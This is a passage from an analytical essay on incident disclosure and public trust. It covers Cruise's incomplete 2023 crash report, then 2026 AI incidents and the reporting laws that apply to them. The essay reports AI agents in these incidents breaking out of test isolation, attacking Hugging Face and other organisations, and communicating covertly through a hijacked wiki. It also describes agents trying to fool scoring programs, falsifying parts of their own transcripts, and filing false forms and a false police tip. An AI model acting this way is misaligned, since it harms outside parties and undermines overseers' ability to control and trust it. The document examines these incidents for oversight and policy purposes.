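Some evidence suggests that the incomplete account tipped the DMV's decision toward suspension. On 16 October, three days after the DMV received the full video, one of its officials was still talking about closing the case before moving on to Cruise's expansion plans, according to a message from a Cruise employee. At a meeting that day, other officials accused the company of misleading them. By early November, Cruise also had a software update that it said would have kept the car still. If Cruise had been candid, it might therefore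 have faced a shorter suspension or none, but nobody can be sure, because the DMV never had to decide on the crash alone.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Its announcement cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention the crash (GM, 2024). Mathews (2024) reports that the decision was a surprise because GM's executives had spent more than a year promising that the cars would return. The incomplete account probably contributed to the closure, since the suspension had kept Cruise's driverless cars out of California while its competitors kept operating. But GM also expected to save more than $1 billion a year, which would have been a reason to close the service even without the scandal.

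The fines were about 0.2% of that yearly saving. A company deciding whether to hide an incident would have little reason to fear fines this small, but good reason to fear losing its permit.

The DMV did not extend the suspension to Waymo, the other company running driverless taxis in San Francisco (KQED). The San Francisco City Attorney, however, repeated an earlier request that the state reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The city had opposed the expansion before the crash, so the request may not be spillover from it.

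### The federal crash-reporting order

The reports that Cruise got wrong were required under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a national rule. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with systems that steer and brake while a human driver stays responsible. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report an alleged crash before anyone has verified it, so these reports, like the vaccine reports in VAERS, may be unverified.

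NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened the crash-reporting rules from 16 June 2025. Companies used to have one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day. They now have five days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must also report a crash if a driverless car needs towing, but not if an assisted car does. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly, and can leave out most of those with damage of $1,000 or less. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, 2025).

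The longer deadline may make first reports more accurate, since companies have five days to investigate. It would not have helped with Cruise, which knew about the dragging before it filed its first report and still left it out a week later.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to withhold the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA can refuse these requests. The narrative matters most to outsiders because it is where Cruise should have described the dragging. If Cruise had written an honest narrative and NHTSA had agreed to withhold it, the public data would have shown a pedestrian injury but not that the car had driven on.

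A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was near the bottom of that range. The current order lasts three years. NHTSA has said it would propose a permanent rule (Mondaq), and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

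### Crashes per mile

The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so the published data don't give crash rates. When NHTSA released its first batch in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and many headlines led with that share. The count could not show whether Tesla's system was more dangerous, because Tesla had far more of these cars in heavy use than most of its rivals. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often hear of a crash only if a customer complains.

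Crash counts can mislead when robotaxi companies drive different distances. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The first has six times as many crashes, but its rate is 2 per million miles, compared with 5 for the second. NHTSA recognised this problem in its settlement with Cruise, which required the company to report its miles in each postcode area every 90 days.

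Even with miles, a small company's record proves little. Cruise said that the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Chance alone makes a single event compatible with a true rate anywhere from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles (a 95% interval, assuming that injuries occur independently). Deaths need far more driving. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is

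e^(−*rN*)

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the same distance.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its record with that of human drivers. In the best-known comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) counted Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but they built the comparison largely from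 public data that others can check.

Most of the dispute is about the crash rate for human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't call the police, and NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes never enter police records. If police recorded 3 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a robotaxi fleet had 3.5, the robotaxis would look worse. But if police missed 32% of the human drivers' crashes, their real rate would be 3 ÷ 0.68, or about 4.4, and the robotaxis would look better. Researchers also have to compare similar roads, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, and decide whether to compare robotaxis with all drivers or only with sober, attentive ones.

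These choices matter less when the gap is as large as Waymo's. The serious-injury result depends on a handful of Waymo crashes, so its exact size is uncertain, but the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is strong. That evidence applies only to Waymo. Cruise's cars had different software, and anyone who judged all robotaxis by one of the two companies would probably have been wrong about the other.

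### Waymo's school buses

Low crash rates can also leave some failures uncounted. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that school bus cameras had recorded its cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times. Five of those incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October over a similar video from Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software in December.

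None of the Austin cars hit anyone. The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact, so Waymo did not have to report these near misses, although NHTSA can investigate them. Local officials found the problem using cameras. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. A parent in Austin had good reason to trust the company less on this point, even if its overall injury record was excellent.

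In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that it had contacted NHTSA the same day. It soon stated publicly that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This account was much more candid than Cruise's first statement because it described the car's behaviour up to the collision, but the comparison with a human driver came from Waymo's own model. NHTSA opened an investigation.

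### What surveys can show about trust

The motoring association AAA asks Americans every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| Early 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| Early 2025 | 61% | 13% |

The largest recent change came in the year before the Cruise crash, when the share of people who were afraid rose 13 points from 55% in 2022. That share did not rise in the first survey after the crash, so the affair evidently did not cause a large, lasting increase in fear nationwide. It could still have slowed a decline, or frightened people for a few weeks in the autumn of 2023.

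A national survey could also miss a change in San Francisco, where people shared the streets with the cars. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis there rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in July 2025. By then Cruise was gone and many residents had ridden in a Waymo. Support may have risen because of those rides, because Waymo had a better safety record than Cruise, or because people were relieved that the state had removed Cruise. Only the last reason would involve trust in the oversight regime.

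Neither poll can separate the effect of the crash from the effect of Cruise's silence about the dragging. Americans learned of both within a few days, and the suspension followed less than three weeks later. Experiments on self-disclosure suggest that Cruise would have seemed more credible if it had been the first to report the dragging, but none examined this crash.

The polls also provide little evidence of what people thought of regulators. AAA asked about riding in the cars, and GrowSF asked about having them in the city. Neither poll shows whether people thought the DMV was vigilant for removing a company that had misled it, or lax for having to learn from another agency what had happened.

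## The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 and what polls recorded

Cruise left its regulators to find the worst part of its crash in a video. In the second half of 2026, five organisations that build or test AI instead announced incidents themselves, including some that no outsider had noticed. They were the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, a British government institute and two small organisations. All the incidents involved AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision by running programs, visiting websites and filling in forms. Pollsters could have measured how these disclosures affected trust by asking the right questions before and after them, but they mostly did not.

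### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without direct access to the internet. Some had accidentally received impossible tasks, and many of these looked for ways to cheat. Some got online, and on 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes largely from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and that OpenAI had invited to investigate.

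Hugging Face announced the attack first. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. This was only partly self-disclosure, because the public already knew about the attack but did not know who was behind it. Gil (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face*, reports that on 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had also accessed accounts on four other services.

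OpenAI's first account was incomplete, as Cruise's had been. But OpenAI expanded its account within a week, while Cruise took a month to correct its written reports and did so only under pressure from GM. Investigators often find more as they go, so a later addition does not by itself indicate concealment. The EU also received notice of the breach. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

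### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, many of them even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

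The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

However, the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated the breach, and its plans to prevent another. METR could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or whether its remedy would work, the questions that matter most to someone deciding how far to trust the company.

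The evidence had gaps as well. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days, then invited them back twice after they questioned how it had selected the data. In total they received about 1,300 transcripts, which are logs of everything an agent did and wrote. That was too much to read in the time available, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Unlike a vaccine, the agents under investigation could also alter the records about them, and they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked.

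OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and some of the others were paraphrased. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

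METR's investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They were unusually open that this affected their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated what to leave out, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers can probably trust the main findings but should not read much into the report's polite tone.

The law firm that investigated Cruise had Cruise and GM as clients, whereas METR did not work for OpenAI. But the law firm had much more time and could examine Cruise's conduct in detail, while METR had no mandate to ask how OpenAI had behaved.

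METR has since called for more thorough investigations, which The Decoder reports would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address them. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. Its August report was one of these narrower investigations, so it was closer to an interim finding than a closing decision. OpenAI published its own report, but METR did not see it in advance or check its claims.

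Another incident makes OpenAI's candour in July look less impressive. In early September the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and that at least one had impersonated an administrator in May. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. If so, the company announced an attack that another firm had already made public and kept quiet about one that few people had noticed, as a lax organisation with good public relations would also do.

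### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress pointed out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. That incident had gone undetected for about three months. The letter also accused Anthropic of refusing to give Congress information it had asked for.

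Anthropic then discovered that its review had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which the company published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. After finding it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

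Rates calculated from these figures are a poor measure of how safe the models are. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. But Anthropic deliberately searched as widely as it could, and most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so including them lowers the rate without making the models any safer. The larger search does give some assurance that the company has not overlooked many similar cases, though one of its own models did the final review.

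These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic reported what it found, but not that it had been monitoring its tests well. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they were accidentally connected to the internet. Routine checks of the connection could have caught the mistake in January.

OpenAI's announcement also made a rival company, Anthropic, more vigilant within two days, a benefit that no opinion poll would record. In the Bayes' rule example, disclosure could raise warranted trust on average only by making overseers more vigilant. Anthropic's review uncovered incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and the company arranged for METR to investigate them. Anthropic said that the initial agreement would run for eight weeks and that it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

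Some overseers also had incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government, often with internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems because a group of agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published its account on 4 August. It was both the operator and part of the oversight regime, so people could reasonably trust it less for losing control of a test and more for detecting the problem and admitting it so quickly.

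The events in the three disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened in tests with reduced safeguards. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that none involved ordinary commercial use. The events are therefore weaker evidence about consumer chatbots than about how companies control their most capable systems.

The rise in disclosed incidents over the summer is also poor evidence that AI suddenly became more dangerous. Two of the incidents disclosed in July and August had happened in January and April, and they were found because someone went looking for incidents. Researchers who use VAERS have the same problem whenever publicity leads people to report more vaccine side effects.

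### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around limits on what they could access. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

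One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that this produced 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. One application dated from May and the other 19 from August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). If Anthropic had noticed the first one promptly, it could probably have prevented the rest.

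The other case attracted more attention. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

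Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Removing web access is the more convincing remedy because it does not depend on the model behaving well, though it makes the tests less like real use.

### The same questions for each disclosure

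| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: visa applications | Anthropic: police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 8 to 13 July | May and August | 18 July |
| When the company knew | By 21 July | By 9 October | Late September |
| When those affected knew | Before OpenAI's announcement | By 9 October, from Anthropic | 7 October, from Anthropic |
| When the company told the public | 21 July, expanded on 28 July | 9 October | 9 October |
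| Who investigated | OpenAI, and METR for part of it | Anthropic | Anthropic; the police checked their own records |
| What the company kept private | Most of the agents' reasoning and some figures | The organisation's name and some details | The organisation's name and some details |

OpenAI's disclosure looks much faster than Anthropic's, but Hugging Face had already noticed and announced the attack. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have noticed the false tip, so Anthropic had to find it itself.

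The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The company took 81 days in all, but for about ten weeks of that it did not know what its model had done, and it told the police within about two weeks of finding out. It is therefore fair to criticise the company's monitoring, but unfair to accuse it of concealment. People who hear only "two months" are likely to assume concealment and trust the company's honesty less, even though the failure was one of competence.

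The tip was also very unlikely to come out otherwise, so an organisation that cared only about being trusted would probably have kept quiet. Philadelphia's police had a record of the tip but no reason to look at a piece of spam, or to suspect that an AI company had sent it. By Liao and Sundar's reasoning about "expensive" cues, admitting to the tip was better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's announcement in July, when Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked.

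Anthropic may have had less flattering reasons to disclose the incidents. They were mild, so the company could look open at little risk. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed the paperwork later that month. Investors might have sued if a known problem had emerged after the sale. But Anthropic had published much more serious incidents in July and September, so it is less likely that the company was disclosing only harmless ones.

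The two companies also made different choices about what to withhold. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. That makes sense while a website still has a flaw that someone could exploit, but less sense for a form that anyone can submit, and both names came out anyway. Once the police had identified themselves, the public no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word, because the police could confirm from their own records that the tip existed and had done no harm.

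OpenAI could hardly hide Hugging Face's name, but it withheld much of the material that other researchers would need to check METR's conclusions. It did let outsiders see over a thousand complete transcripts, which was riskier than writing its own summary because it could not know what they would conclude. OpenAI's right to remove information from the report reduced that risk but did not eliminate it.

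### Two reports on one event

In October 2026, agents run by a small evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Both organisations published reports on the same day in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events and says that the agents impersonated its staff but reached no private data.

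Neely (2026) summarises both reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and they went looking for answers on Epoch AI's site. The firm redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one. In its report, the firm admitted several failures of its own, including a lapse in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluation firms get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

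Neely argues that both organisations were candid because each knew that the other would publish. This fits the earlier calculation about staying silent, in which hiding an incident benefits an organisation only if exposure is unlikely. A second report also lets readers check the first. If Trajectory Labs had left out the return visits to the site, Epoch AI could have reported them, much as the full video showed what Cruise had omitted.

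This only works when the affected organisation knows that something happened and can describe it. Epoch AI had the expertise to do so because it studies AI professionally. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and a small business might never work out who had been testing its website. Neely also concedes that two reports are a weak basis for general conclusions and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

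Few people will have heard of either organisation, so their reports are very unlikely to have affected national opinion, though they may make other evaluation firms more careful.

### What the polls recorded

The most useful poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 September 2026, after the summer's disclosures but before the visa applications and the police tip. It asked American adults about several subjects that are easy to confuse.

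| Result | Share | What it is closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% | Trust in the product |
| Have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | Trust in the operator |
| Support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% | Demand for oversight |
| Are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Fear of later systems |

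Quinnipiac had also asked about harm and good in March, before any of these disclosures, and the answers had changed little by September. If the summer's incidents made Americans much more pessimistic about AI in their own lives, the effect had faded by then or something else had offset it. But most of the incidents happened in laboratories and affected companies' servers, so people could reasonably take them seriously without expecting AI to harm them personally.

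The 74% who distrust AI leaders include 45% who have no trust in them at all. Only 3% trust them a lot. A single poll cannot show whether trust had recently changed, so these figures don't establish how the companies' conduct over the summer affected it. The question also combines honesty with competence. Someone who had followed the Anthropic cases closely might have become more confident that the company would admit a problem and less confident that it would notice one.

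None of the four results measures trust in the oversight regime. People might support independent standards because they trust whoever would enforce them, or because they think nobody competent is in charge now. Both groups would give the same answer, but a good investigation might reassure only one of them.

Americans were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33%. The poll followed a summer of news about agents escaping control. That news evidently did not make runaway agents most people's main worry, though it may have changed the minds of some of the 33%.

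Two other polling organisations came closer to asking about regulators. Navigator found that 48% of respondents most trusted outside experts to regulate AI, and Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Navigator asked respondents to choose whom they trusted most, while Ipsos asked about a single institution. The Navigator result suggests that many people would welcome investigations by bodies like METR, but neither result shows whether any disclosure changed people's minds.

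### Why none of this isolates the effect of disclosure

A poll taken after a disclosure reflects the incident, the way it came out and everything else in the news. Suppose that learning of a break-in lowers trust in a company by 8 points, and that hearing about it from the company itself restores 5. A pollster would record a fall of 3 points. The pollster would record the same fall if the break-in cost 3 points and nobody cared who announced it. In the first case candour is very valuable and in the second it is worthless, but the polls would be identical. (These numbers are invented.)

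Many people may also have missed the news. If 30% of adults heard about an incident and their trust fell by 10 points, the national figure would fall by only 3 points. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by about 4 points by chance, so the fall would be hard to detect. Nearly all Americans had heard of the Johnson & Johnson pause, but that vaccine was offered nationwide, whereas a spam message on a police website affected almost nobody directly.

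OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made their disclosures within two weeks of each other that summer, so a poll in August would have captured the reaction to all three. A daily poll in October might have isolated the reaction to Anthropic's report from the reaction to the other disclosures, but the police criticised the company on the day it published, so the poll could not have separated the effect of the company's candour from the effect of the criticism. There was also no comparison group, not even an imperfect one like that in the studies of the AstraZeneca suspensions.

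An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could describe the false police tip to participants and randomly vary how it came to light, telling some that the company had reported it and others that the police had traced it. A third group could read that outside investigators had confirmed the company's account. Participants would then answer separate questions about the model, the company, the authorities and their willingness to use the product. A comparison group that read nothing would show whether trust after the company reports an incident is higher than when people never hear of it, or only higher than when the police uncover it.

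No published study appears to have tested how disclosing a real AI incident affects trust in the people who are supposed to oversee the technology. Among the nearest work, Nikolova and Angrisani ran an experiment on how people respond to learning about advances in AI. News that a technology has become more capable might make people more or less trusting, but they don't learn from it whether anybody detects and corrects the technology's failures. The experiments on Brian's confession varied how a fault came to light, but participants didn't rate a regulator.

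## AI incident reporting laws and who may read the reports

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about most of their 2026 incidents, though no law required it. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since adopted a reporting requirement, and New York and Illinois have laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Under these laws, the reports go to officials, so the public has little chance of finding out whether the officials act on them.

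### What companies must report, and to whom

The EU rules below follow the AI Act as amended in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the amendments in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the state deadlines, and *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) describes the securities rule.

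| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who gets the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Usually a national authority, which tells the European Commission | No reports |
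| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", which the Act defines as above | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office | No reports |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
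| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office |
| US securities rules, for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The filing itself |

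Under the AI Act, high-risk systems include those meant to screen job applicants, decide who gets welfare benefits or control an electricity supply. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to act. The reporting duty probably applies to few systems so far, because the EU has postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

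The reporting rule for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already applies. It sets no deadline in days (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), but a voluntary code of practice does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). They must also describe the chain of events and the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The final report contains much of the same information as a closing decision, but the company writes it and the public doesn't see it.

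Most of these deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months, and during that time a two-day deadline would have achieved no more than a 15-day one. The code of practice deals with this partly by making companies check news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report problems. These measures would not have revealed the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because nobody outside Anthropic had noticed it.

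### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but it may not have been required to. Nobody died or was hurt, and no critical infrastructure failed. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has advised that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its advice is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that OpenAI did have to report this break-in, but that the law may not cover future ones.

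The Act also exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the break-in happened during a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers say this puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Two parts of the Act suggest otherwise. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. Article 55 also makes developers assess risks that may come from a model's development, so the Act seems to cover at least some of what happens before release.

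The AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, is acting as though it has the power to investigate. Constantin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that both companies were under investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking them about the incidents in late November.

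California's officials said the break-in did not meet their threshold. Most of SB 53's definition requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents did. But that part applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

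New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but their laws use essentially the same definition, so they probably would not have required a report of the break-in either. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold for reporting.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The securities rule did not apply to OpenAI, which is not a listed company, and state data-breach laws apply only when certain kinds of personal information leak. Six large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised controls and audits in a White House accord in September 2026. In October a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. The same month, the technical standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta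 still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a breakout.

Vague definitions leave companies much of the decision about what to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI filed nothing with the AI Office about two other incidents. In one, its agents took over a German-language wiki. In the other, independent researchers said OpenAI agents had tried in May to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had been doing harmless tasks. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading "serious" narrowly.

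That reading is defensible, since the Hugging Face attack was the most serious of the three incidents. But Hugging Face had itself announced the attack, so the AI Office received a report on the one incident it would have heard about anyway.

Companies have also been slow to tell victims and the public. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics website run by Australia's Medicare, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

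### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers. The mandatory reporting systems revealed none of them. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Make companies report near misses.
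2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out *safe harbours*, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

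With the first two, a law could cover a test that went wrong without injuring anyone, which is the gap the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The third addresses the narrow scope of inquiries such as METR's, since EU law does not require an outside investigation. The fourth would have helped with RubyGems, where outsiders and OpenAI disagreed about what the agents had been doing. Better rules on keeping data matter because agents can tamper with their own records, as METR found.

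Adding near misses would also bring in many trivial reports. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found only four serious break-ins. A regulator that asked for every unexpected action would need a large staff or a good filter. Defining a near miss narrowly, for example as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would reduce the number of trivial reports.

None of the seven is a duty to publish the reports. Sharing lessons across the industry would help rival developers avoid the same mistake but could leave the public no better informed.

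### The case for keeping reports confidential

The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, investigations, criminal proceedings and national security. Supporters of confidentiality also argue that companies will be more candid if their reports can't be made public. Aviation's confidential reporting system works on this principle. Confidentiality would also prevent the kind of misreading that followed when the US government published unverified reports of vaccine side effects.

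The earlier invented example about silence shows why this might work. Trust in that example fell from 0.60 to 0.55 if a company admitted an incident and to 0.25 if someone else exposed it. Suppose the company can instead report in confidence, and that trust falls only to 0.55 if the story comes out later, because the company can show that it told the regulator. The average results are as follows, where *q* is again the chance of exposure.

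| What the company does | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hides the incident | 0.60 − 0.35*q* |
| Reports it in confidence | 0.60 − 0.05*q* |
| Announces it | 0.55 |

Reporting in confidence is better than hiding whenever there is any chance of exposure. But it is also better than announcing the incident unless exposure is certain. A confidential channel could therefore bring in incidents that companies would have hidden, and also give them a reason to stop making public announcements like Anthropic's. (The calculation leaves out fines and lawsuits.)

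Security is another good reason for secrecy, but mainly until the company has fixed the flaw.

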